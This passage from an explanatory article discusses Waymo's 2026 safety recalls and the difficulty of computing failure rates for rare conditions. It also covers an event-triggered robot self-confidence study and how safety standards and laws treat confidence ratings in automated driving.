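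On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall for closed lanes followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had no final fix by the end of the month, so for now it is keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem before it filed the recall.

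A repair may not fix even the problem that prompted it. NHTSA is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

These failures can occur even when the average record is good. Waymo told Senator Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't affect these figures.

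The number of incidents alone also cannot show how well the cars handle closed lanes. In February, the fleet was driving over four million miles a week. At that pace, it would have covered about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, or about two million for each of the 11 incidents. But most of those miles had no closed lanes. The failure rate would be 11% if the cars came across 100 closures, but about 0.1% if they came across 10,000. As with the laps in fog, calculating a failure rate for a rare condition requires counting how often it occurred.

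None of these events proves that a confidence rating was miscalibrated, because operators don't publish their ratings. A car that entered a closed lane may have had a high rating, or a low one that didn't make it stop. Requests for help don't reliably indicate low confidence, since Waymo's cars sometimes send them even when their software could confidently proceed. An inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) found that companies also disclose little about their remote assistance. To test calibration, outsiders would need the ratings and outcomes from ordinary trips as well as failures.

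### Updating the rating when something unexpected happens

Constant reassessment would let a rating reflect a lane that closes during the trip, but it can take too much computing. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested a compromise in which a robot reassesses itself only when events depart from its expectations. They built it on Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the framework from the delivery truck example, and added a way to compute model quality during a task:

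1. Before setting off, the robot simulates its task ten times. It computes a rating for finishing on time and stores its predicted position for each second.
2. Once a second, it compares its actual position with the prediction.
3. If the difference is too surprising, it repeats the simulations from its current position, including any obstacles it has just seen, and reports the new rating to a supervisor.

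The measure of surprise is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. It is close to 1 for an expected result and close to 0 for a very unexpected one. Suppose the robot should have travelled 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but an obstacle stopped it at 3 metres. For a normal distribution, the measure is then 0.046, the probability of being at least two standard deviations off. With a trigger threshold of 0.05, the robot would reassess itself. An error of only 13 cm would trigger a reassessment if the threshold were 0.9.

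The researchers ran a small wheeled robot 20 times in each of three conditions, both in simulation and in a laboratory. The value was significantly lower when the robot met sandbags or a blocked path missing from its model than when the model included the sandbags.

The researchers then tested seven trigger thresholds in simulation. With higher thresholds, the robot reassessed itself more often, and its rating stayed closer to one recomputed at every step. But each reassessment took about 46 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds for a surprise check. The test also doesn't show whether the ratings were calibrated, because the researchers compared them with the robot's own more frequent ratings, not with actual success rates.

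In ten live demonstrations, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The robot reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered it round the box by remote control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and drove on to its goal. The supervisor was one of the researchers, and the box carried a visual tag that made it easy to recognise, so the demonstrations don't show how well an ordinary operator would handle an unfamiliar obstacle. They also involved only one robot and one supervisor. In a fleet, a single event like the blackout could trigger reassessments and requests from many machines at once.

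### What standards and laws ask for

The main standards and laws for such systems don't set a numerical test for a confidence rating. For example, none of the five texts below gives a maximum ECE or a minimum AUROC.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's equipment works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, as in San Antonio. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must review within three years. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from March 2023, requires developers of autonomous products to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory.

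Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Those for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery were originally due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

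UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping with a driver on board. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules for automated driving and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft calls for a safety case and for reporting from vehicles in service. UN regulations of this kind don't bind the United States, where all the Waymo events took place.

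| | Operating limits | Unfamiliar conditions | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Developers specify the function and its limits | They look for unknown hazardous situations and reduce the risk to an acceptable level | They watch for new hazards after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Training and test data must suit the intended conditions | Developers treat gaps between the data and real use as a source of errors | They plan safety measures for the period of operation |
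| UL 4600 | The safety case covers what happens when the product leaves its intended conditions | The argument must deal with gaps in the developer's knowledge | Indicators track whether the argument still holds |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Instructions for use state the accuracy and how the provider measured it | The system must be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies in its surroundings | Performance must stay consistent over the system's lifetime |
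| UN Regulation No. 157 | The system works only within its approved conditions | It hands over to the driver or brings the car to a safe stop | The manufacturer monitors safety incidents, and the car records key events |

UL 4600's indicators resemble the assumption monitors described earlier. An operator could use one to check whether helpers answer within the assumed time, and a breach would mean that part of the safety case no longer holds. But UL 4600 lets the developer choose the indicators and limits.

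The numerical requirements in Regulation No. 157 concern driving. For example, after asking the driver to take over, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts an emergency stop on its own. Each car therefore has its own helper, the driver, which is not guaranteed in a driverless fleet with shared helpers.

The rules are also unclear about what counts as a safe response when help is slow. Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for the "minimal risk condition" that a car must reach when it can't continue. On Smith's reading, a car that pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4.

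California's utilities regulator collects a figure that comes closer to measuring the problem. It requires robotaxi companies to report every stop of 120 seconds or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The 1,593 stops in the blackout were counted this way. The count measures the result of asking for help, not the accuracy of the confidence rating that led to the request. Waymo normally treats these figures as confidential but disclosed the blackout total voluntarily.
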